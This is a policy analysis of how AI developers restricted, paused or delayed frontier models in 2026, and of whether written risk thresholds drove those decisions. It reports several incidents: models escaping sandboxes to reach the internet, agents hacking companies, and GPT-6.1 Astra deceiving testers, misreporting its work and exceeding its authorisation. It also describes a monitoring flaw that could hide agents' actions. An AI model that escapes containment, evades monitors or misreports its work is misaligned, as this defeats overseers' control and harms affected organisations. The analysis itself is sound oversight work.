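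Readers disagreed about the footnote. One commenter discussing *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the conclusion that the policy had failed to control the release, suggesting that Anthropic saw a specific danger in this model rather than the unexpected leap in general intelligence that the policy was written for. That may be what Anthropic meant, but if hacking was serious enough to keep a model from the public, the policy left out an important danger.

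A limited release also makes it harder to say when duties tied to release begin. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the company's risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company did not meet this requirement. The argument depends partly on when a model available only to selected partners counts as publicly deployed.

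In October, Amodei cited the restriction on Mythos to answer the charge that Anthropic cared only about winning. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, before its safeguards against hacking were ready, and opened it to the public in June. Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

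Four months is a generous estimate of the delay. Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had required. Only nine weeks passed between the limited release in April and the public release on 9 June, and some of the time before April would have gone on ordinary testing. The public release was also of a newer model than Mythos Preview. Even so, Anthropic restricted a product it could have sold, and if it was several months ahead, no rival could immediately supply the same abilities.

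### One model at two levels of access

Anthropic released the new model in June under two names. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it to a few trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme whose partners already had access to Mythos Preview.

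Anthropic treated the model as having crossed its policy's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so the policy required it to maintain strong protections against that kind of misuse. The policy did not require the restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic chose to impose.

Releasing both a restricted and an unrestricted version of a model lets a developer preserve some of the useful work that safeguards block. In the invented example of the medical model, mitigation cut the risk tenfold but blocked most of the useful research. If the company could also give an unrestricted version to vetted laboratories, it would recover some of that research without giving everyone the same help. Safeguards would still block legitimate users who lack that access, such as an independent security researcher whose requests Fable 5 refuses.

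The arrangement also protects less as the number of partners grows. If each partner had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one partner would do so in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners and about 39 per cent with 500. A developer that adds partners one at a time could judge each addition harmless but still accumulate a large total risk, as with the series of releases discussed earlier.

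OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In both cases the developer sold the model but withheld some abilities from most users. A company can therefore comply with a threshold while giving up much less than the wording might suggest, provided that the blocks work.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task and that users' images leaked as a result.

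Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the setup of its own services, and had used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company also barred internet access. One flaw, in the common data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems.

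OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to the statement in The Tribune, its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a modest standard, because an agent might still find a harder route, or be noticed escaping but do damage before anyone stopped it. Barring internet access reduces both dangers but does not remove them, because the agents in OpenAI's exercise had escaped from closed environments.

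Outside evidence was also incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

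This was the broadest stop among the six decisions, and OpenAI accepted a commercial cost to make it. It also had the clearest cause, because a model had reached the internet when it was not supposed to. Nobody had to decide whether a model gave "meaningful" help or could break into "many" systems, but OpenAI still had to judge when it was safe to restart.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the "bar" for release

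During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking first.

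Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, which suggests a fixed minimum. But Jain also said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes OpenAI as balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Without a score for the bar, an outsider cannot tell whether every model with these faults would have failed, or whether OpenAI would have released a more capable model with the same faults.

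The Preparedness Framework could have provided a reason for the decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra had Critical hacking ability, as its predecessor did, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of the model itself taking harmful actions. A tendency to exceed instructions would have been evidence that those safeguards were insufficient. Jain instead cited a general standard for release.

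The decision had some drawbacks for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI made it just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to wait. Customers would not want a programming assistant that misreported its work. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

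*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. This is the closest of the six cases to a full refusal, but OpenAI withheld only one version. It planned to keep the base model and train it further for later GPT-6 models, and by November it was reporting test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

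### Delays at Meta and Anthropic

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. According to KTVU, Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access during a test run by the security firm Irregular. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Those concerns could have come from a threshold in Meta's framework, the August incident or a general sense that the model was not ready. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so he had a reason to show that Meta could restrain itself.

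Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Besides running further tests, Anthropic used the time to work on security and data. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and begun to review its training data. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse more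 reliably. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a pause on new advanced models in general. The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November fits better with a delay that covered only some models.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the timing offers little evidence that a threshold did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it would delay pretraining by more than a month. Fifteen days later, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its staff may have privately reached that conclusion earlier, so the dates don't rule out a connection.

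In remarks quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei also rejected a general halt, partly because of AI's "great benefits" and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A six-week delay gives up only a small part of those benefits but, by his account, a substantial part of a lead over American rivals that is rarely more than a few months. This cost-benefit argument supports a short delay but would not obviously support a long one.

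Critics doubt how much the delay cost Anthropic. Tech Trenches notes that the company's commercial products continued to appear on schedule and that nobody outside the company had seen the original date for pretraining. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay, but they were also joining an index that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it would expose Anthropic to legal action. In it, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

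### What triggered the decisions

Only one of the six decisions, the one on Fable 5, was partly due to a written threshold, which accounts for the model's biological safeguards. Two cases discussed earlier also involved thresholds. These were Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger safeguards in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. The developers released all three models with protections. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident, while the restriction of Mythos Preview, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pretraining delay were based on broader safety judgements. Meta's delay could fit either of these two groups.

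This pattern of few dramatic refusals to release a model could be a sign that thresholds are working. Most thresholds require a developer to add safeguards, not abandon the model, and a developer that expects to reach one can prepare. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic saw its policy as an economic incentive to build safeguards in time, because it would lose customers if it could not release new models. If the incentive works, the company finishes the safeguards early and does not delay the release.

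But the thresholds also did not cover the problems that led to the strongest responses. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and disregard for instructions, which are faults in behaviour rather than levels of ability. OpenAI's September pause concerned a weakness in its own systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, for which the company had no threshold.

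The developers' willingness to act without a rule is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that they do not treat their frameworks as a complete list of reasons for caution. But it is hard to rely on, because a developer that delays one model on general grounds could use equally general grounds to release the next one on schedule, and outsiders have no written standard for comparing the two decisions.

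The cases also differ in what the developers gave up. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers but let selected partners use it, and gave the public a blocked version of its next model. Meta's delay, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponement moved work to a later date. OpenAI gave up one version of a model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the six decisions committed the developer to giving up an ability permanently.

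### Decisions that outsiders never see

These cases are not representative, because developers largely choose which decisions and incidents to make public. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about the incident, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic announced in April that it was restricting Mythos Preview, but Amodei did not give his estimate of the cost until October, after a critic had attacked the company.

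Some decisions may never become public. A developer might abandon a partly trained model because early tests show it approaching a threshold, or decide not to begin a project. If thresholds have stopped several projects in this way, the known cases make them look weaker than they are. The known cases could also overstate the effect of thresholds, because a developer has little reason to announce that it found a model close to a threshold and released it after a lenient judgement.

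These cases also do not show how often Google DeepMind or xAI has held back a model. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but a list of releases would not include any models that Google withheld.

Even a well-documented delay may prove little about the rule behind it. A company that expects a release to cause embarrassment, customer complaints or a lawsuit will want to wait whether or not it has a risk threshold. The length of a delay is also hard to establish without the original schedule. If a company planned a March release, found in January that fixing ordinary faults would take until May, and then announced a two-month safety delay, outsiders would wrongly believe it had postponed the release for safety.

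### The record that would show a threshold had prevailed

A risk cap and a cost-benefit rule often lead to the same decision, so the public can't tell from the decision alone which rule a company followed. In the invented example of the medical model, unmitigated release had the higher net benefit, so a company that chose mitigation would be putting a cap ahead of its own estimate of the benefits. But if the company had put the unmitigated risk at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, unmitigated release would save no lives on balance and mitigated release would save 30, so a cost-benefit rule would favour mitigation too.

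To show that a threshold had prevailed, a company would need records made at the time of the decision:

- The threshold, the required safeguards and the pass marks, with a date before the company tested the model.
- A finding that the model had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards fell short.
- The company's own estimate that releasing the model anyway would do more good than harm, including the harm from weak safeguards.
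- A decision to withhold or restrict the model because of the threshold, with evidence that no law, recent incident, product fault or commercial advantage would have led to the same result.

The evidence would be stronger if the company kept to its decision after a competitor released a similar model, because the company would then have more to lose by holding back.

Mythos Preview meets part of this description. Anthropic thought that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even after a general release, and it gave up some of its lead by restricting the model. But no threshold required the restriction, and Anthropic may have believed that the harm from ordinary cyberattacks would outweigh the benefits of a general release. Its decision is therefore compatible with a cost-benefit rule that counts those attacks. GPT-6.1 Astra has no published threshold, and there is no sign that OpenAI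 thought releasing it would do more good than harm.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures make such a record unlikely. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not list a model's benefits among its grounds for judging safeguards, so it could apply a threshold faithfully without recording that the benefits exceeded the risks. An estimate of the benefits would have to come from elsewhere in the company, such as a product team's case for release. Anthropic does compare benefits with risks in its Risk Reports, but since February 2026 few of its rules could require it to withhold a model after finding that its benefits exceed its risks. An evaluator with an employee's access might find the missing documents at either company and, if the company allowed it, publish their contents.
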